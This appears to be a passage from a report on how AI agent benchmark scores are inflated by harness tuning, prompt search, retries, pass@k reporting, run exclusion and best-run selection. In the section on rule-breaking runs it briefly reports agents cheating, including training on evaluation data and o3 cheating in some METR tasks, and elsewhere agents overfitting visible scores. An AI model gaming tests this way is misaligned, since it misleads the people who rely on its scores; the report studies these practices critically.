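The two findings are compatible. HAL ran the same models in both kinds of harness, so its comparison is better evidence of the harness's effect. The Open Agent Leaderboard compared its best agent with the top entry on each benchmark's leaderboard, which might use a different model. It also took the best result from several general agents, while HAL used only one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who reanalysed HAL's data, found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, which wasn't built for that benchmark. They also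 caution that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

Even without tuning, the choice of general agent affected scores. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 73%, 67%, 66% and 62% in four general agents. Other comparisons of general harnesses have found smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

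Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing models in the harness that people will use if the leaderboard is meant to predict performance in use, or trying several harnesses and taking the best if it is meant to show the most a model can do. In the second case, the selection effect applies to the published score.

### The winning prompt and the procedure that found it

After a search, a team might want to estimate at least two things. One is how well the winning prompt will do on new tasks, and the other is how well the whole tuning procedure does on average. The team could measure the second directly by repeatedly tuning on a new sample of tasks with the same budget and scoring each resulting prompt on new tasks. A customer who receives one finished prompt needs the first estimate, while a company that will retune its agent for every customer needs the second. The winning prompt's score on the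 tasks used to choose it tends to be too high as an estimate of either.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after tuning. It works as follows:

1. Tune within a fixed budget, then freeze a shortlist of the prompts found.
2. Take questions that the tuning didn't use and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
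4. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

SIREN then randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times to calculate a confidence interval. The interval allows for luck in both scoring and weighting the prompts. It doesn't show how much the result would change if someone ran the search again, because the shortlist stays fixed.

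Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven small open models. They tuned prompts in two ways, by random search and with the prompt-optimising software DSPy, using four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. This gave 44 comparisons for each subject and method. The first three columns of results show how far each kind of score was, on average, above a reference value. The last two show how often it correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt:

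| Subject and method | Winner's score | Winner scored on held-out halves | SIREN | Correct verdicts, winner's score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

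These figures are biased in SIREN's favour, because the reference value is calculated with SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 random splits. The rule also gives higher-scoring prompts only slightly more weight. Each prompt's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the gap between the winner and the reference includes any real advantage of the best prompt.

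The column for held-out halves gives a better idea of how much was luck. The researchers picked a single winner on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, again averaging over ten splits. These scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the ordinary winner's in all four rows. Luck of that size is modest but enough to reverse a close comparison.

For Yi-1.5, the choice of estimate changes whether tuning the prompt appears to help. With a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the model scored 19.6% on maths with the default prompt. The prompt that won the DSPy search scored 21.4%, or 21.1% on held-out halves, while SIREN's estimate was 19.3%. A customer who got the winning prompt would probably do slightly better than with the default, but one who got a typical prompt from the shortlist would not. The table uses the weighted shortlist to judge every method, so it counts the improvement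 shown by the winning prompt as a wrong result.

### Whether the gains last on held-out tasks

Ding and colleagues also tested their tuned harnesses on tasks that the search hadn't used. Outside ALFWorld, the gain was smaller than on the search set in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. In 4 cases, the tuned harness did worse than the original. Two of these were on SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers had found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computing, and so had counted the whole gain as a possible real improvement. Checking for shortcuts therefore can't replace a test on new tasks.

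A common safeguard is to choose among candidates using a separate validation set. This raised average held-out scores by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, and it made the result worse in 6 of 16 cases. The validation set can also be too small. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites work by Hu and Tang on programs that keep any change that raises the score. With 16 selection tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, and the gap was far smaller with 256.

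Some tuned prompts keep much of their gain on new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program used 24 validation tasks to tune the prompts of an agent that writes research reports. On 500 held-out tasks that shared no topics with the earlier ones, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the validation tasks but highly significant. However, the tuning and the final test used the same scoring method, so prompts that merely suited that method would also have kept their advantage.

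Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can also share its quirks. On LiveMath's test set, the tuned harness for the smallest model correctly answered all 53 questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. On ALFWorld, the tuned harnesses were almost perfect even on kinds of task that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search. The proposer was probably trained on material about this well-known benchmark and wrote rules that covered the held-out tasks too.

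Xu and Chen studied this problem in preregistered experiments that began in autumn 2026. They started from a search that had apparently rescued a small model trained on the biology of ageing. The gain had held up on fresh questions, but audits found that the original setup had produced no readable answer to any of the 556 questions in a later re-evaluation. The software had also been sending the model the correct answer with every question, including the fresh ones, so testing on fresh questions couldn't reveal the error.

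A later experiment used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts after reading failed attempts, on a larger model. Two GEPA searches raised the model's accuracy on held-out questions about ageing from 20.3% to 54.0% and 54.5%. The gain of about 34 points was real and carried over to new questions, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. On questions about mortality, the tuned agents answered "Yes" about 95% and 98% of the time.

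Xu and Chen did not preregister the comparison with a fixed answer in that experiment, but they included it in the next one. This time, GEPA's prompts beat the fixed answer on FPB, which tests the classification of financial news. On MMLU-Pro, three of four searches ended with the prompt they had started from. These results come from modest-sized models answering short questions, so they are only indirect evidence about large agents. Still, comparing results with a trivial baseline takes almost no effort and would reveal the same problem in any benchmark with a small, fixed set of possible answers.

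### Visible and hidden scores in long searches

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, tests agents that do the tuning themselves. In each of its 29 machine-learning tasks, an agent has 24 hours to improve a solution and may submit as often as it likes. It sees a validation score after every submission but never sees the score on a hidden test. For each agent, Bespoke Labs averages both scores over time and calculates

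relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

where V is the average validation score and T the average hidden score. An agent with 0.60 on validation and 0.54 on the hidden test has a gap of 10%.

A positive gap means that less of the visible performance carries over, but Bespoke Labs warns that the gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the hidden data may be harder. It is a stronger sign of overfitting when the hidden score falls while the visible one rises, as happened at times when Claude Fable 5.1 was working on a task to make language models run faster. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which also tests agents on machine-learning research, found that an evolutionary search's scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while its scores on hidden settings declined.

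AutoResearchExam's hidden tests use new data for the same task, so knowledge of the task still helps. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier attempts into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents starting from scratch. The average hidden score rose from 0.441 to 0.547 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.403 to 0.447 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A developer who has worked on a benchmark for weeks can put many such hints into a prompt. The hints may bring real gains on hidden data for the benchmark's tasks without helping on other tasks.

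### The model launches of September 2026

Readers of a launch announcement usually can't tell how much tuning lies behind a score. In one week around the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared their published results on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. These scores are not directly comparable because they came from different setups, which the companies only partly disclosed.

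The companies also used numbers from elsewhere in their comparison tables. Google said it used other companies' own figures unless it noted otherwise, and Meta said it drew on a mixture of its own runs, public leaderboards and rivals' announcements. Several rows in OpenAI's table repeated Anthropic's figures exactly. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the setup is the same. But a company may search for the best configuration for its own new model and compare the result with an older or less carefully tuned score for a rival.

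The same model could get different scores in different companies' tables. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. Google's table also listed 75.4%, but Google had copied that number from Anthropic, so it wasn't independent confirmation.

On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% for Opus 5 and 46.7% for Sol. Marie attributes such differences to some mixture of benchmark version, harness, tools, budget and scoring. Opus 5 led by 7.3 points in Anthropic's results and by 3.6 in Meta's. But a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would conclude that Sol was almost 20 points better.

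## Retries and repeated attempts

Two developers can run the same model in the same harness and publish very different scores if one gives the agent several attempts at each task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so an agent that fails a task once may solve it on the next try. How much this raises the score depends on how the developer combines the attempts and who decides whether one has worked.

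### Three ways to count attempts

Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the share it solves in all k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, along with the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. They consider pass@k suitable for work like programming, where tests can confirm that an agent has found a solution. Customer service needs pass^k because the agent has to succeed every time.

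If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the agent's chances on that task are

at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

k successes in k attempts = p^k

The benchmark score is the average of these chances over all tasks. Two agents with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different scores on the other two measures:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
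| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retrying helps the first agent a lot and the second not at all. A reader who knows only that pass@1 is 50% can't work out pass@4, because putting 50% into the formula gives 93.75% for both agents, even though the second agent's pass@4 is still 50%.

Most real agents fall between these extremes, like the hypothetical agent described earlier, which always solves 60% of tasks, never solves 20% and has an even chance on each of the rest. Publishing the best of ten full runs adds only about 1.5 points to its pass@1 of 70%, but counting every task solved in any of the ten runs raises the score to almost 80%. Its pass^10 is about 60%.

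Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of TAU-bench's retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. A 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks quite dependably and others only occasionally.

In practice, an evaluator makes n attempts at a task, sees c successes and estimates both measures for some k no larger than n. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, the unbiased estimates are

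pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

each averaged over the tasks. Suppose 6 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts. Four of these contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 96.7% and pass^3 is 16.7%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that estimating pass@k by putting each task's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives results that are too low on average. For example, an agent that solves a task half the time has a true pass@2 of 75% on that task, but if an evaluator makes only two attempts, this formula gives 62.5% on average.

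The notations pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, labels GPT-4o's 25% score "pass@8". That can't be right, because extra attempts can't reduce pass@k below pass@1.

### Who decides that an attempt has worked

People use "retry" for three different practices. In the simplest, an agent checks its own work during a run. A coding agent might write a repair, run the project's existing tests, find that one now fails, and revise the repair. It never sees the official grade, and it submits one answer. Users can benefit in the same way, because they have the same tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that, on a set of short programming problems, rerunning a model when its code failed the example tests could match much more elaborate agents.

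A developer can also run several separate attempts and have a scorer pick one to submit. The scorer may be another model, a set of visible tests or a majority vote. This can work in real use too, as long as the scorer uses only information a user would have. The gain depends on how well the scorer identifies good attempts.

Finally, a developer can keep trying until the official grader accepts an attempt, or make k attempts and credit the task if any of them passes, which is what pass@k measures. This requires an answer key, because the developer uses the grader to pick the successful attempt. Someone who asks an agent to fix a new bug usually has nothing like SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests, because nobody has fixed the bug yet. Benchmarks also start every attempt afresh, so mistakes have no lasting effect, whereas a shop can't restart the conversation after its agent has sent a refund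 to the wrong customer.

Guessing can also raise an agent's score when it gets several attempts and its answers are checked against a key. On multiple-choice questions with four options, an agent that picks at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 68%.

Some real tasks come with a dependable checker. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked. For such tasks, pass@k realistically measures what an agent can achieve. It is also useful to safety evaluators, who may care more about whether an agent can ever do something dangerous than about how often it succeeds.

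### What mass sampling did for AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode showed how far repeated attempts could take a weak model. For each programming-contest problem, as Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe, the system worked as follows:

1. It wrote up to a million programs.
2. It ran them on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total.
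3. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on newly generated inputs.
4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the hidden tests. The best single model, with 41 billion parameters, solved these shares of problems:

| Programs written per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
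|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation problems | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Test problems | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | no result |

Each tenfold increase in programs added between 2 and 9 points, so further gains soon required a very large number of programs. The gains also depended on selecting good programs. When Li and colleagues picked ten programs at random without filtering them, writing more programs made almost no difference. Filtering and grouping the programs improved the results, but scores stayed far below pass@k, the score a perfect selector would achieve.

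AlphaCode's score depends on both selection by a scorer and retries against the official grader. The system narrows its programs to ten and gets credit if any of them passes. That is reasonable for a contest, where human competitors also submit repeatedly and learn whether each attempt passed. Li and colleagues allowed selection to use only information that competitors have, and capped submissions to prevent an unreasonable number of attempts at the hidden tests. In simulated contests, removing the cap improved AlphaCode's average ranking from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, while submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

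Later work on repeated sampling found a similar gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, quotes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. But where no automatic checker existed, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model improved little beyond several hundred attempts. A pass@1,000 score can therefore be far higher than the score a user could get without an answer key.

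### What developers report

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified. The main score, 77.2%, was an average over ten trials. For the second, a "high compute" score of 82.0%, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded repairs that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. Anthropic states that this process used no information from the hidden tests.

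The extra 4.8 points are therefore a real gain from selecting among attempts without an answer key. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or their cost, and customers couldn't use Anthropic's internal scoring model to choose among their own attempts. The 77.2% score is a better guide to what a customer would get from a single attempt, although the prompt for that run also told the model to use tools heavily and write its own tests first.

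Some 2026 launch results are also single-attempt success rates (pass@1). The website Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, released in June 2026, gives a SWE-bench Verified score of 95.0%, averaged over five trials. Averaging over trials makes the pass@1 estimate more precise but does not inflate it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, gives both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code:

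| | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

Astra leads by about 32 points with one attempt and 31 within four, so the number of attempts hardly affects the comparison. With three more attempts, Astra solved 93% of the tasks it had failed in a single attempt, so those failures were mostly bad luck. Sol solved only 29% of the tasks it had failed. OpenAI used the one-attempt scores in its main comparison table.

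OpenAI made a less cautious choice when it ran its models at several levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result for each benchmark. In a note below the tables, it describes these scores as "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best of several configurations introduces the upward bias described earlier, even if the model attempts each task only once. Customers can also set the effort level, but they can't know in advance which level will do best on their own work.

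Readers can badly misjudge a score if they overlook the number of attempts. Huang found that four agents' pass@4 scores on tau2-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than their pass@1 scores. In one domain the difference reached 24.6 points. A developer that compared its own agent's pass@4 with a rival's pass@1 could therefore make its agent look much better than an equally good rival.

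### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

Pass@1 can rise for years while agents remain unpredictable on individual tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on the 165 questions in GAIA and on 26 TAU-bench airline tasks, leaving out the 24 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. They turned off random word sampling wherever they could.

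For a task with measured success rate p̂, they define outcome consistency as

(2p̂ − 1)²

and average it over the tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. For the two invented agents with a pass@1 of 50%, the true consistency would be 0 for the one that always has an even chance and 1 for the one that always solves the same half of the tasks. Five runs give only a rough measurement, however. A task with an even chance of success would average 0.2, because the five results rarely split evenly.

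Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The researchers also combined consistency, robustness (such as coping with a reworded request) and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results) into an overall reliability score. This score improved only slightly over the 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. It rose moderately on TAU-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

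Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that the measure counts repeated failure as consistency, so a model that never solves anything scores a perfect 1. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for failing every time.

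The study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, and other harnesses might make agents more consistent. Its overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted the three qualities. The finding that agents often fail tasks they can solve is better supported, since it comes directly from repeated runs.

How much an agent's inconsistency matters depends on whether someone checks its work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code. The same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds unsupervised. A high pass@k has some value to the programmer, who can ask for another attempt, but the company issuing refunds needs a high pass^k.

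### Putting the budget beside the score

Every extra attempt takes money and time, so a score from repeated attempts is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. In July 2026, METR set out a general framework that treats an agent's score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can be money, tokens or time. A leaderboard usually reports one point on this curve.

The score at one budget is enough if the curve soon flattens, because a larger budget would hardly change the result. If the score is still rising at high budgets, METR thinks evaluators need a measure that shows how it grows. They could report how much the score rises each time the budget doubles, or how much it costs to reach a chosen score.

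The budget can also affect which model leads. Without the grouping step, AlphaCode's models with 9 billion and 41 billion parameters both solved 16.9% of validation problems when they wrote 1,000 programs per problem. With a million programs per problem, the larger model solved 31.8% and the smaller one 30.1%. The larger model also needed more computing to write each program, so its budget was larger for the same number of attempts.

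An agent that takes less time can also score higher. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The times make this a stronger result than the scores alone, because they show that Astra didn't do better just by working longer.

METR also discusses a measure called "cost-of-pass", which Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025:

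cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

When an agent is retried until an attempt succeeds, the average cost of a correct answer is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If agent A charges $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $4 on average. If agent B charges $0.60 and succeeds 20% of the time, it costs $3, so B looks like the better buy.

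That calculation leaves out the cost of checking which attempts worked. METR recommends counting all costs. If a person has to spend $5 of working time checking each attempt, a correct answer costs (2 + 5)/0.5 = $14 from A and (0.60 + 5)/0.2 = $28 from B, so A becomes the cheaper option. A benchmark's grader checks attempts almost for free, which makes cheap, unreliable agents look more economical than they would be in use. The formula also has to be applied to each task separately. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50%, but no amount of spending on retries will solve the tasks it can't do.

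Buyers decide how much weight to give cost. Huang subtracted a cost penalty from the success rates on tau2-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best choice until the penalty reached about 5 points of success for each dollar spent per conversation, when the cheaper o4-mini overtook it.

### When a retry-based score is honest

If it meets four conditions, a score from repeated attempts can accurately measure what a user would get. The first is that the developer sets the retry rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team that has saved ten attempts per task can calculate pass@1, pass@5, pass@10 and a majority-vote score in a few minutes, then publish whichever compares best with its rivals' scores.

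The developer must also disclose the rule in enough detail for others to apply it. "Several parallel attempts" is too vague, because the score may differ greatly between 4 attempts and 400. Readers need to know the number of attempts, the method of choosing between them and any rule for stopping early. METR notes that giving every task the same budget is different from giving hard tasks more, even if the average is the same.

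The published cost should cover everything needed to produce the answer, including the failed attempts and the scorer. If an agent makes ten attempts at $1 each and a scorer costs another $2, the leaderboard should list a cost of $12 per task beside the score.

Finally, users must be able to apply the same rule to their own work. Visible tests, majority votes and scoring models that the developer sells or releases meet this condition. A benchmark's hidden answers don't, so a pass@k score based on them should be clearly labelled and not compared with pass@1. If a developer builds the attempts and the scorer into a product that takes one request and returns one answer, the whole process counts as a single attempt. A leaderboard can then list the product's pass@1 score like any other, along with its higher price.

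## Deciding which runs count

An attempt at a task doesn't always end in a clear pass or fail. The machine may crash, the agent may run out of time, or the grader may never run. Someone has to decide how such attempts affect the score, and often that means deciding whether to include them in the denominator.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 62 succeed, 30 fail and 8 crash. If the team counts the crashes as failures, the score is 62/100, or 62%. If it drops them, the score is 62/92, or 67.4%. If it reruns the eight crashed attempts, the score could end up anywhere from 62% to 70%. Other events leave similar choices:

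| What happened | Ways to count it |
|---|---|
| The machine crashed | failure, drop or rerun |
| The agent ran out of time | failure, grade the unfinished work, or rerun with more time |
| The model's provider returned an error | failure, drop or rerun |
| The model or its provider refused the task | failure or drop |
| The agent seems to have cheated | success, failure or drop |
| The grader never ran | failure, drop or grade it later |
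| One full run has finished | stop or make another |
| Several full runs have finished | publish the average, the latest or the best |

Readers rarely learn which option a team took. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) checked the code of 50 popular projects for evaluating and training agents, and none showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. The projects also had different rules for handling these runs. The coding benchmark aider counts a crashed attempt as a failure, while AgentBench leaves attempts that ended in an error out of the denominator.

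The rule for which runs count can change the gap between two agents. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless submitted none for 4, although both used GPT-4o. Masters and colleagues calculated that Agentless led by 15.6 points if missing repairs counted as failures and by 13.3 points if only submitted repairs counted. The 15.6-point gap is more useful to a customer, who still has a broken program if the agent submits nothing.

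### Crashes and who caused them

Dropping crashed attempts avoids penalising an agent for a faulty server, but it assumes that those attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's experiment with machine resources suggests that this assumption can be wrong. Tripling the resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashing attempts would have failed anyway. If the same were true of the eight crashes in the example, 62% would be more accurate than 67.4%.

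An agent can also cause its own crash. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the memory limit, so dropping the crashed runs would excuse a poor choice by the agent.

Some benchmarks therefore sort failures by cause. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on running computer infrastructure, restarts an attempt without scoring it if the setup fails before the agent begins work. Once the agent has begun, every attempt counts. An agent that damages the system so badly that the grader can't run scores zero and doesn't get another try. *OptiArena* (2026) allows reruns when its own software crashes, but not when the agent's program causes a timeout. If a fault forces it to exclude a whole game, it excludes that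 game for every model in the comparison.

Infrastructure failures can be common enough for these rules to affect scores substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excluded roughly 27% of recorded attempts as infrastructure failures before analysing why agents fail on Terminal-Bench. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining attempts, counting the excluded ones as failures would lower its score to 44%.

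Service errors are harder to classify, because customers will encounter them too. A slow service can also use up an agent's time without producing an error. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect.

### Time limits and refusals

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's harness, Gemini CLI, to 68% in Claude Code. After a timeout, the benchmark grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of graded timeouts passed.

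The time limit can also create a gap between harnesses. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, which helps someone waiting for an answer but doesn't mean they could solve many more tasks.

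*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, five of which the paper names. Those five are worth 5.6 points on the 89-task benchmark, so a team that gave its agent extra time only on them could move up several places on the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench reduced this problem in version 4.0 by giving every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never exceed. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the model's output limit.

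Refusals lowered a leading score on a benchmark of 32 tasks in which agents speed up scientific programs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent by the average share of running time it saves. The provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs because it flagged their content as related to cybersecurity or biology. The model scored 59.4% with those runs counted as failures, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

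The lower score suits a buyer with similar work, because they would be blocked too. The higher one better measures how well the model speeds up programs when it is allowed to try, but it covers fewer tasks than the other agents' scores. Liu and colleagues used the lower score in their ranking and published both.

### Runs that break the rules

Cheating matters most when a team publishes its best run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each program's score was the chance that it would rank a late flight above an on-time one. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on examples meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven with the highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the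 agents' averages.

The researchers checked every delivered program and published a reason for each verdict. They cleared seven programs that their automatic checks had flagged. They also cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have put the model well above expert performance.

### Rechecking only the failures

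Rechecking only the failed attempts biases a score upwards, much as dropping only failed tasks does.

Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed. Let a be the share of true successes that the grader records as failures, and b the share of true failures that it records as successes. Then

recorded score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

score after correcting only the failures = p + (1 − p)b

If an agent's true success rate is 60%, and 5% of successes are recorded as failures and 5% of failures as successes, the recorded score is 59%. A perfectly accurate review of only the recorded failures raises the score to 62%, because the failures recorded as successes still count. Reviewing the recorded successes as well would bring it to the correct 60%.

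Rerunning failures can inflate the score further because it gives the agent extra attempts. If a team reruns ten genuine failures because they look odd, and each has a 30% chance of passing, the agent gains three successes on average. *Async-RBench* (2026) guards against this by rerunning only attempts with a documented infrastructure fault and never choosing the best of several valid attempts.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) excludes runs under a rule that can raise the pass rate but can't lower it. Its researchers read all 1,910 exchanges between agents and a simulated user, and found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. They exclude a run for such an error only if the error could have changed a criterion that the run failed. This keeps runs that the error didn't affect, but it also keeps runs in which a wrong answer helped the agent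 pass.

The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected some pass rates that had been too low and others that had been too high. Five tasks with pass rates of 15% or less rose above 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. On another task, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A broken setup had left the old grader without the right answer, so it had accepted wrong ones. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions and found that scores changed by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same.

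### How much identical runs differ

Even when every attempt ends cleanly, luck affects the score. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one case, a model set to zero temperature wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

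Scores can vary more on benchmarks with fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues ran two agents three times each on their 32 tasks and found standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. On a single task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 even though every run started from the same state.

A few repeats may not be enough to rank similar agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Scores across runs of the same pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

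Repeating runs on the same machine doesn't remove the machine's effect on the score. Besides the 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench described earlier, Anthropic found that giving agents five times as much memory raised their SWE-bench score by 1.54 points. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

### Which full run to publish

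Suppose a team makes five full runs of one configuration and publishes the best. The selection formula gives an average gain of c(5), or 1.16, times the standard deviation between runs:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Gain from publishing the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, lowest | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, median | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
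| SWE-bench Verified, highest | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Accelerate Bench, two agents | 2.5 and 4.4 points | 2.9 and 5.1 points |

The figures for Accelerate Bench are rough because they are based on three runs per agent. For the median configuration on SWE-bench Verified, publishing the average of the five runs would remove this bias and cut the run-to-run error from 1.5 points to about 0.7, without requiring more runs.

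The gains from reporting the best full run are much smaller than those from reporting pass@5, which was 18.5 points above pass@1 for one of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. But they are harder to detect, because a team can still label its best run pass@1. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about choosing a run this way after seeing the results.

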